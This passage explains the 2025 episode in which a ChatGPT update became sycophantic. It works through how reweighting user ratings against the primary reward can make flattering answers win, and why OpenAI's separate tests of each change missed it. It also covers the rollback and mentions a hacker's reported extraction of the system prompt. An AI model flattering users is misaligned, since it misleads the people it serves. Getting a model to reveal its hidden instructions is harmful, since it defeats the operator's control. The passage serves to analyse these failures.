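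A change in weights can reverse which answer wins, even if the same people give the same ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, but 2 points lower on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

The episode therefore shows how much the weight given to a feedback source can matter, but it isn't evidence of a small rater pool's influence. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had rated an answer, the pool would have contained 500,000 people. OpenAI hasn't said how many users rated answers or how unevenly the ratings were spread among them.

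OpenAI's tests also failed to stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the positive results from users. It released the update and later called that decision wrong.

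Testing the changes separately may have hidden the problem. Suppose an honest answer leads a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Each change looks safe alone because the honest answer still leads by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the changes may have contributed to sycophancy in combination.

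OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt (the written instructions the model receives before a conversation) to quickly reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt could also have contributed to the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain it. OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, however, prohibited sycophancy, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the update clearly contradicted them.

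OpenAI could separate the effects of the prompt and the training by running the old and new models with each version of the prompt. It could also measure the effect of user ratings by training versions with every combination of the three changes it named, which would take eight training runs before any repeats. OpenAI doesn't report either test in its two accounts. It also doesn't say in them whether the primary reward signal came from paid raters, AI judges or both, so an outsider can't tell whose preferences had been limiting the flattery.
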